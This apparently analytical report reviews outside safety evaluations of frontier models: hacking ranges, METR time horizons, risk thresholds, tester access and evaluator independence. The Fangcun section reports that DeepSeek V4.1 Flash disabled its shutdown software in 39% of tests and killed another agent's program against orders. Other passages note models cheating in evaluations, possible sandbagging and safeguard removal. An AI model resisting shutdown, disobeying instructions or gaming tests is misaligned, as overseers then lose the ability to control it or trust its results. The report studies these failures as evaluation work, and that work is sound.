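The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, using a method similar to item response theory, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

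### How much ten attempts can show

K3's one success in ten is compatible with a very wide range of true success rates. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The exact 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* so low that even one success would be surprising, and values so high that only one would be:

- At the lower limit, the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, so 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025 and *p* ≈ 0.3%.
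- At the upper limit, the chance of no more than one success is 2.5%, so (1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025 and *p* ≈ 45%.

At the observed success rate of 10%, an attacker with ten tries at an identical network would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be about 3% at the lower limit and more than 99% at the upper limit.

The same calculation for ExploitBench gives an upper limit of about 9%, since (1 − 0.086)^41 ≈ 0.025. K3 could therefore have failed on all 41 flaws even if it has a small chance of reaching full code execution on flaws like these. It is still clearly well below the leading models, which succeeded on about half.

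It is doubtful that the results within either test are independent. The 41 flaws all come from one program and differ in difficulty, so a model that lacks a technique may fail on many of them for the same reason. The ten attempts at The Last Ones all used the same network. The interval from 0.3% to 45% is a range for the rate UK AISI might find if it ran K3 on that network many more times, and the rate on a network with a different layout could fall outside it.

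Such small counts change easily. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts, while UK AISI later gave its total as three of ten. Mythos Preview's count rose from three to six when the institute tested a newer version. K3's one success is not enough to show that it completes the range less often than GPT-5.5, but it is stronger evidence that K3 trails a model with seven successes.

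Failing all ten attempts would also have proved little. A model with a true success rate of 10% would do so about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With slightly worse luck, the institutes would have had no completed attack to report from the same model, K3.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones is easier than a real company network in several ways. It has no security staff looking for intruders and no defensive software. A model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so it can try easily detected methods until one works. The designers also made sure that a path to the goal exists, while a real network may not have one. The model starts inside the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in from outside.

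The success rate is especially hard to apply to a real attack because the range has no alarms. Nine failed attempts in the range only used up tokens. In a company with good monitoring, the first failure might lead staff to close the gap the attacker was using, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026) provides some evidence about defended systems, from a different set of simulated networks. Leading models sometimes got past defences on individual machines, but their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs when defences were active. This suggests that defences would reduce K3's chances of success but might not stop every attempt, though this is an inference from other tests. UK AISI has said it plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

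On 21 July, two days before the K3 assessment, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which could make them look more capable than they are. A model that finishes a range through a shortcut in the test software hasn't shown that it can attack a company. The joint assessment doesn't describe a check for such shortcuts in K3's successful attempt. K3 succeeded only once, so if it used a shortcut that time, most of the evidence that it can complete an attack would be lost.

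### "Small, weakly defended" systems

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's one success that it can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. This is much closer to a threshold finding than a score of 32% or an average of 17 steps is, because it specifies an ability, a kind of target and the conditions under which the model can succeed. It also doesn't depend on how capable other models are, so it would still hold if K3 fell further behind American models.

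The wide confidence interval barely weakens this conclusion because, as with jailbreaks, one genuine success is enough to show that something is possible. But the interval leaves uncertain how often K3 would succeed, and therefore how useful it would be to a criminal.

UK AISI had described Mythos Preview in nearly the same words in April, after it became the first model to complete the range. The institute seems to apply a consistent rule that a model that completes The Last Ones can attack small, poorly protected networks. A threshold determination includes a rule like this, but many of the developers' own documents don't have one.

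But neither government has called this level a capability threshold or said what should happen when a model reaches it. The tests also don't show that a model at this level could cause severe harm. An attack on one small company would fall far below OpenAI's standard for that. Cheap attacks on thousands of companies might come closer, but the range doesn't test that. UK AISI wrote in May that its evidence on hacking does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

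### After the weights came out

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released K3's weights under a custom licence. UK AISI had said that after the release it would test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With its own copy of the model, the institute could run all 70 narrow tasks and try to draw out more ability through further training. The joint assessment was last updated on 12 August, and UK AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October, includes no later post devoted to K3. The institute may have run the tests without publishing the results.

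AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said on 24 October it had reduced the offensive hacking capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, whose weights it planned to publish too. For an open-weight model, removing an ability could protect people better than refusal training, though users might restore the ability with further training. An outside tester could check Moonshot's claim by running K3 and K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, then training K3.1 Pro on hacking problems and testing it again.

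## Tests of autonomy and unsafe behaviour by non-profit and private evaluators

The government hacking tests covered attacks that a person tells a model to carry out. In a loss of control, the model itself acts against the people running it, so no malicious user is needed. The danger depends on how much a model can do without help, and on how it behaves when finishing a task conflicts with its instructions. METR, an American non-profit, has measured how much Grok 4 and several Chinese models can do alone. Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tested DeepSeek V4.1, examined how the model behaves when someone is about to shut it down. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has set its own thresholds and judged other developers' models against them.

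### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and a model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. They start each task without prior context, as a freelancer would, so someone who already knew the code would be quicker. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human completion time.

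If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the curve gives the model's chance of success *p* as

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*k*,

where *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. METR gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (58/12)^*k* = 4 and *k* is about 0.88. Doubling the length of a task therefore cuts the model's odds by almost half, and it would complete a four-hour task about 22% of the time.

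The table gives horizons on METR's original set of tasks. The Grok 4 and OpenAI figures come from METR (2026). Those for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a secondary table that appears to reproduce METR's values without their margins of error.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | – |
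| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 19 minutes | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | – |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 minutes | – |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 48 to 165 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 minutes | 48 to 235 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 68 to 281 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 minutes | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 173 minutes | 81 to 411 |

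METR added Grok 4 on 20 July 2025, 11 days after its release and a month before xAI published a model card. The result placed Grok 4 among the strongest models of that summer, but the top of its uncertainty interval is almost five times the bottom. These intervals account for how the result might change with a different set of tasks. Because the models attempted largely the same tasks, comparisons between them are probably more reliable than the wide intervals suggest, but the 15-minute gap between Grok 4 and o3 is still too small to rank them.

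In January 2026, METR enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and o3's from 94 to 121. METR published no new figure for Grok 4, and comparing its old figure of 109 minutes with the new horizons would make the model look weaker than it was.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

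Most of the DeepSeek and Qwen figures fall in this flat stretch, where a small difference in ability can change the horizon a lot. That may be why V3 scored almost 33 minutes on an earlier set of METR's tasks but only 19 on the set used for the table. R1's 27 minutes is over 40% longer than V3's 19, but R1 was not necessarily over 40% more capable. The gap between R1 and Grok 4 is more meaningful because nearly all of it lies above 30 minutes.

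### What METR concluded about risk

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), published six weeks after R1's release, describes 76 tasks that test hacking, AI research, ordinary software work and what METR calls autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself elsewhere and keep itself running. METR made all the tasks easier than the real activities, so, like OpenAI's tests, the tasks are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it.

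R1 did fairly badly. Its horizon on this set was 35 minutes, slightly longer than that of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released the previous September. METR found no strong evidence that R1 could carry out cyberattacks, replicate itself or do other autonomous work better than a human expert who spent more than half an hour on it.

METR also gave R1 six open-ended AI research problems, on which it performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile with 16 hours for each problem. Both 16-hour scores come from shorter attempts. R1's is the best of 32 half-hour attempts, and a human score is the better of two experts' eight-hour attempts. METR concluded that R1's abilities were "likely insufficient to significantly accelerate" progress in AI algorithms.

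These conclusions come close to threshold determinations, because METR named specific abilities and judged that R1 probably lacked them. METR acknowledged that elicitation was the weak point. Less than a week of adjusting the software around R1 had noticeably improved its results on practice tasks, and METR thought that more work, or further training for this kind of task, might improve them a good deal more. For example, R1 sometimes made up the output of a tool it had never run, and further training, which anyone with the weights could attempt, might well fix that.

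METR also did not check whether R1 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, though it did check GPT-5 a few months later. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an automated review of GPT-5's written reasoning to judge that the model was probably not sandbagging, and asked OpenAI a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR used the review and OpenAI's answers to assess whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

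Grok 4 appears in the same progress report only as a model that METR had evaluated. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list that runs to November 2025, includes three reports on Chinese models (V3, R1, and a joint one on DeepSeek and Qwen) but none on Grok or Kimi. METR therefore supplied a measurement for Grok 4 (109 minutes) but no judgement of risk, and its tracker doesn't link any number of minutes to a level of danger.

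### The missing horizons for newer models

In August 2026, METR's tracker listed Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models with no time horizon. It also had none for DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3. METR warns against drawing conclusions from such gaps, since it lacks the staff to test every release.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are only a rough substitute for missing test results. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open ones reached the same level about 4.4 months later.

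This seems to be mostly extrapolation. As of August, METR had logged no open-weight model since Kimi K2 Thinking. That model trailed by more than 4.4 months, since its 58-minute time horizon was about the same as the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released eight and a half months earlier. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* puts the best open models a similar 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and reports that the gap has widened since R1.

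METR's test is also becoming too easy for the best models. METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because the set has too few tasks that these models fail. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, likewise warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR could reassure people about R1 because R1 failed at many of the tasks it tried. When a model completes nearly all of them, the test can't offer that reassurance or show how much further the model's abilities go.

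### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory set its thresholds before sorting models by them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's technical report from July 2025, covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory took its approach from a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

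Each area has two lines. A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. The lines divide models into three zones, and each zone has a prescribed response:

- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

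*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes adding a "yellow line" to policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need much more rigorous assurance.

The laboratory assigns a risk to a zone by considering the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. This is broader than a threshold based on capability alone. Two models with equal knowledge of pathogens could presumably belong in different zones if one ran behind filters and the other was free to download.

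The laboratory found that all the recent frontier models it assessed were in the green and yellow zones, and none had crossed a red line. Taken at face value, this statement includes a threshold, a finding and a consequence, and DeepSeek's and xAI's own documents contain no statement like it.

The reassuring half of the finding is harder to rely on than the other half because it assumes that the tests fully elicited each model's ability, which METR did not claim to have done even for R1. The position of the red lines is also open to dispute. *Towards AI-45° Law* itself calls it essential to build a scientific consensus on where such boundaries belong. Without that consensus, the red lines are one laboratory's opinion of what is intolerable, as OpenAI's High and Critical levels are one company's. Another group could set a line elsewhere and reach a different verdict from the same scores.

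A yellow result deserves more attention than the headline about red lines suggests, because the prescribed response to it is controlled deployment, which is no longer possible once a developer has published a model's weights. The July 2025 findings came too early to cover DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 or any Grok model after Grok 4.

Academic groups in China have started to build similar tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a frontier-risk benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

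### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 34 evaluations of whether it would exceed a user's instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times reports that, after being warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions expressly told the model to allow the shutdown.

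Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. It ran the tests through DeepSeek's public interface from 4 to 25 October, starting 13 days before the release. The first runs may have been on the earlier V4 systems that Fangcun compared with the new model. If any of the headline figures include an earlier version, they describe a slightly different model from the one people use.

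The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its work and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. A model determined to survive would have had little reason to obey the instruction. Fangcun's researchers interpreted the result similarly, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". In another test, the model stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere with it. That result is more worrying than the 39% because the model disobeyed a clear instruction.

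An operator can add a sentence that permits shutdown, but must think to do so. In the week after its release, the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens, more than any other model, on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Even rare misbehaviour would occur often at that scale, though most of this use probably never involved a shutdown warning.

Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the assessment did not mean Fangcun had found problems specific to DeepSeek, and that he wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models. According to Global Times, V4.1 matched or came close to the leading closed models in several areas. If so, the 39% may reflect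 how companies train AI agents in general more than anything specific to DeepSeek.

Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The 2% could be too low if the model behaved well because it detected the test and would behave worse in ordinary use. It could also be too high if the model disabled the software because it took the situation for an exercise. As with jailbreaks, a single bad result disproves a claim that the model always accepts shutdown, but good results cannot prove that claim, however many there are, if the model can detect tests.

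### Behaviour and loss-of-control thresholds

The 39% result is hard to relate to a loss-of-control threshold because developers don't agree on what such a threshold should measure. Fangcun's result has no bearing on OpenAI's levels for AI self-improvement, which concern an ability, because a model could disable every shutdown program it met and still be very bad at AI research. Until xAI dropped its limit in June 2026, that limit was a rate of lying on MASK, which doesn't involve shutdowns. Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't name resistance to shutdown as one of its seven areas. Some developers leave the subject out, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework 0% for failing to justify its exclusion of risks such as loss of control.

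A test like Fangcun's has the same limitation as a jailbreak test when the threshold is based on capability. Switching off a program within reach takes little skill, and a weak model might do it as often as a strong one. To escape the control of a competent operator, a model would also have to hide what it had done, get computing power elsewhere and keep going when people tried to stop it. METR's replication tasks come closer to testing these abilities, but its published conclusion about replication concerns R1, a far weaker model than V4.1 Flash. Combining METR's measurement of one model with Fangcun's observations of another does not produce a determination about either.

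Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told Global Times that training alone can't ensure safety and that developers also need to monitor models while they run. Fangcun's results support that advice whether or not the model has reached any risk threshold, because an operator monitoring an agent can notice that it has disabled its shutdown software.

Outside findings are easier to interpret when the developer has published a threshold for the ability being tested. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. This was her own interpretation, and "dramatic" is open to argument,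 but she could compare the evidence with a published threshold. xAI's June 2026 framework has no measurable threshold for loss of control, so anyone conducting an equally detailed study of a Grok model would have to invent one.

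## How access to the model limits an outside assessment

Even with a clear threshold, an outside tester can study only what the developer makes available. Anyone can download DeepSeek's R1 and examine it directly, but most people outside xAI can only send messages to Grok 4 and read its answers. Outsiders can therefore test R1 more thoroughly, even though xAI eventually published more about Grok 4's dangerous capabilities.

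### Five levels of access

| Access | What a tester can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat product | What an ordinary user can get from the model | The developer's instructions, and whether the model or a filter refused |
| Public programming interface (API) | Success rates over many attempts, with the tester's own system prompt and tools | What the model could do if nothing blocked it |
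| Interface with safeguards off | What the model knows and can do when it doesn't refuse | What further training could add |
| Weights | The effects of further training, and the model's internal workings | The training data, the developer's own tests and the safeguards on its hosted service |
| Weights and internal records | Whether the developer's claims match its tests and decisions | Anything the developer deliberately conceals |

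The two public levels of access can give different results for the same model. Grok 4 did better on the virology test on xAI's website than through its API. An API gives testers more control, but in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that when testers have only public access, the developer's safeguards can hide the model's full capabilities, and request limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics.

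A developer can solve both problems by giving testers a special interface. According to Charnock and colleagues, it might include a version of the model without refusal training, a switch for the filters, and the model's unedited reasoning, which helps testers tell a refusal from a real inability.

"Black-box" testing uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such testing can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every possible input. Testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. The paper contrasts black-box access with "white-box" access to the model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and internal test results.

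In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms disagreed, dismissing the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside universities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but credits it with producing results that match how the system would behave in practice. Black-box testing may well be enough for a question such as how often Grok insults its users. But a capability threshold concerns what a model could do without its refusals, which its ordinary answers may not show.

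The public tests of Grok 4 by security firms fall below the lowest level in two recent proposals. Charnock and colleagues' first level includes control over the filters and a version of the model without refusal training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, and the first also requires control over the filters, along with several versions of the model and some private company information. The paper estimates that such an audit would take a few weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000, whereas Cisco spent less than $50 on its test of R1.

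The second level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. That last check would be valuable for Grok, whose safeguards have changed within days of a launch. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception, are not yet feasible.

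Time limits what testers can do with their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who wait until a model is public don't face this limit, but people are already using the model during their tests.

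Developers have reasons to limit access. A version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could help a dishonest tester plan an attack, and detailed output can reveal trade secrets about the model's design. Casper and colleagues suggest giving testers secure rooms at the company's offices, or research interfaces that run tests on a model's internals without letting anyone copy it. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a system that protects both the model and the test, though only on small models that weren't in public use. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

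### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model may fail a test problem because it lacks the ability to solve it, or because it refused, was blocked by a filter or needed better tools. Solving a problem in a fair test does show that the model can solve it, so its score is a lower bound on what it could do on those tasks.

A simple formula shows how the shortfalls combine. Suppose a model could solve a share *c* of the tasks if a tester drew out its full ability. The actual set-up draws out only a fraction *e* of that ability. The model refuses a share *r* of the tasks, and filters block a share *b* of the rest. If these effects are independent, the score is

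*s* = *c* × *e* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*).

With *c* = 60%, *e* = 80%, *r* = 25% and *b* = 10%, the score is about 32%, roughly half of the 60% the model could achieve. Switching off the refusals and filters raises the score to 48%. A tester who has the weights can also try to increase *e* through further training, but can't be sure of having reached its maximum.

This explains an apparent disagreement about what tests can prove. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian lawmakers that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but "cannot show that it is safe." OpenAI, by contrast, treats a model's poor performance on a well-run test as good evidence that the model is below a threshold.

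OpenAI's inference works only if the tester can set a lower bound on *e*. Suppose a model scores 20% with its safeguards off, and the tester is confident of having drawn out at least 80% of its ability. Then *c* is at most 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%, so the score gives an upper bound on *c* as well as a lower one. Without that confidence, the same score could come from a much more capable model.

Even a developer with complete access can fail to get a reassuringly low upper bound. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

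A score can also be too high if the model makes lucky guesses, has seen the questions in training or finds a shortcut in the test software. Deeper access reduces the effect of luck. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. A tester who sees only one answer records a success or a failure, but one who sees the probability the model gives each option can record 0.3. Over the same number of questions, the second tester's score varies less by chance.

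### How refusals hide growing ability

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much dangerous capability refusals hide in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the "safety gap", and found that it grew with model size in both families.

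The assessors estimated dangerous capability by multiplying the model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, by the share of openly dangerous requests it answered. On WMDP, they took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so they got a score even when the model would have refused to reply. The requests came from a new set of 1,111 about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

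The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, so the product of their accuracy and the share of requests they answered stayed below 0.05, whatever their size. Without safeguards, some models answered up to 95%. At that rate, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.

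Someone who tested only the original models would have concluded that the larger ones were no more dangerous, although they contained far more knowledge. The gap grew because the refusals blocked access to more knowledge, not because larger models refused less. One exception was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which answered many dangerous requests even with its safeguards on.

The measure does not correct for guessing. A model that knew nothing and guessed on WMDP would get 25%, so with a 95% answer rate it would have a "dangerous capability" score of 0.24. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, 55% accuracy means it knows about 40% of the answers, and 85% means it knows about 80%. On that assumption, the largest Llama model knew roughly twice as much as the smallest, a bigger difference than their scores suggest.

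Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than WMDP's harmless ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. It could also understate the danger, because removing the safeguards can reduce a model's ability along with its refusals. One removal method lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Results from two families of models with fairly light safeguards don't establish a general rule, but they are strong evidence against judging an open-weight model by a test with its refusals in place.

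### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

For its August 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it better at dangerous tasks. The study, by Wallace and colleagues, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Zhang argues that testers should specify the attacker this way before they begin. An amateur with only a week would get much less out of the same weights, so a worst-case score means little unless the reader knows which attacker it assumes.

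The team compared the trained model with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four more biology tests.

| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Trained gpt-oss compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known practical knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
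| Mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, so the comparison with o3 supported releasing gpt-oss. An outsider who relies on the comparison also has to trust OpenAI's judgement of o3.

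The comparison with rival models is uneven because OpenAI gave only gpt-oss the extra training and didn't set the rivals up with the same tools. When the rivals refused to answer, OpenAI's team used jailbreaks and repeated attempts. In SecureBio's tests, the team let R1-0528 browse the web, and it also tested a Perplexity web research product that was apparently based on R1. But neither is the same as training R1 for the task, so the gap of 3 to 5 points might shrink or disappear if R1-0528 had the same training. SecureBio's results don't cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 because both came out after the analysis.

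This bias made the comparison cautious for OpenAI's purpose. The company wanted to know how much danger gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, and the uneven conditions probably exaggerated the addition. For someone assessing R1-0528 or Kimi K2, the same bias makes the results falsely reassuring. The most useful results for that person are those in which a rival without similar training did as well as the trained gpt-oss. Kimi K2 matched it on little-known practical knowledge, for example, and would probably have done better still with such training.

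In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The model improved on professional-level hacking challenges by less than the margin of error. Without hints, every model, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the training had little effect because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. The other techniques they tried added no more than four percentage points.

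This suggests that ordinary tests understate an open-weight model's hacking ability less than its biological ability. UK AISI likewise thinks its own hacking tests only slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But OpenAI trained gpt-oss on only 264 hacking challenges and gave it fairly simple tools. Many of its failures came from managing time poorly or abandoning a promising approach too early, which better software or a stronger general model might fix. ExploitBench scores also changed a lot after simple reminders, so a first result may not be close to the maximum.

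### What the weights don't show

Any well-funded group could repeat the gpt-oss study on DeepSeek V4 Pro without DeepSeek's approval, but repeating it on Grok 4 would require xAI's help. In principle, an undocumented open-weight model is therefore easier to assess than an undocumented closed one.

Outside testers have rarely used this advantage fully, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI did so with GLM-5.2. Large models are also expensive to work on. The Safety Gap Toolkit can remove safeguards only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end chips, so Dombrowski and colleagues had to write separate software for the largest Llama.

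Access to a model's weights also doesn't give assessors its training data, which could show whether the developer removed dangerous material or whether the data included test questions. Without tests, this information can mislead. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved.

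Outsiders who download a model also can't learn from it what the developer's own tests found. DeepSeek may have had a reason to worry about an ability that no outsider thought to test. Charnock and colleagues note that even a little information from the developer can help. For instance, when METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

Finally, the weights don't include the hosted service around the model. A copy of R1 doesn't show how well DeepSeek's filter works or whether anyone at the company looks for suspicious accounts. This matters fairly little for the worst kinds of misuse, since a serious attacker can run a private copy. It matters much more for Grok 4, because xAI's "low risk" verdict depended on its safeguards. Outsiders can try to get past those safeguards, but they can't see how often the filters miss a harmful request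 or what xAI does when it catches one.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

Kimi K3 was as hard to examine as Grok when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. Moonshot's hosting limited the institutes to some of their hacking tests, and they did not explain why. When outsiders test a model on its developer's servers, the developer may see the questions. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

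The institutes had better access to the closed American models, which they could run with the outer safeguards off. They don't mention a similar arrangement for K3. This could put K3 at a disadvantage, because any refusals or blocked requests would lower its score. However, K3 attempted the attacks, so refusals probably explain little of the difference in scores.

The narrow range of tests is a bigger problem, because K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores covered more skills. If K3 is better at attacking websites, for example, than at exploiting browser flaws, the overall score would not show it. The institutes' finding that K3 was well behind the best American models would probably hold up under more thorough testing, since the difference on ExploitBench was so large, but the real gap could be smaller than the one they measured.

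## How independent the outside evaluators are

An evaluator with excellent access to a model can still choose easy tests, describe the results generously or withhold them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers, data and money. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working as new models come out. Few of the groups that tested Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi clearly meet all these conditions, and the rest fall short in different ways.

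### Five questions

Frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI, also covers access, freedom to choose methods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. These concerns suggest five questions to ask about any evaluator:

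- Who pays?
- Who grants access to the model?
- Who chose the tests?
- Who can block publication?
- Who gains from the result?

Payment threatens an evaluator's independence most when the developer can shop around. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues want AI companies to pay into a common fund whose administrator picks the evaluator. They also oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that would give evaluators a reason to be alarmist, just as shopping around gives them a reason to be lenient. In other professions, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators would find it hard to stay under such a limit because there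 are so few frontier developers.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who chose the tests | Who can block publication | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
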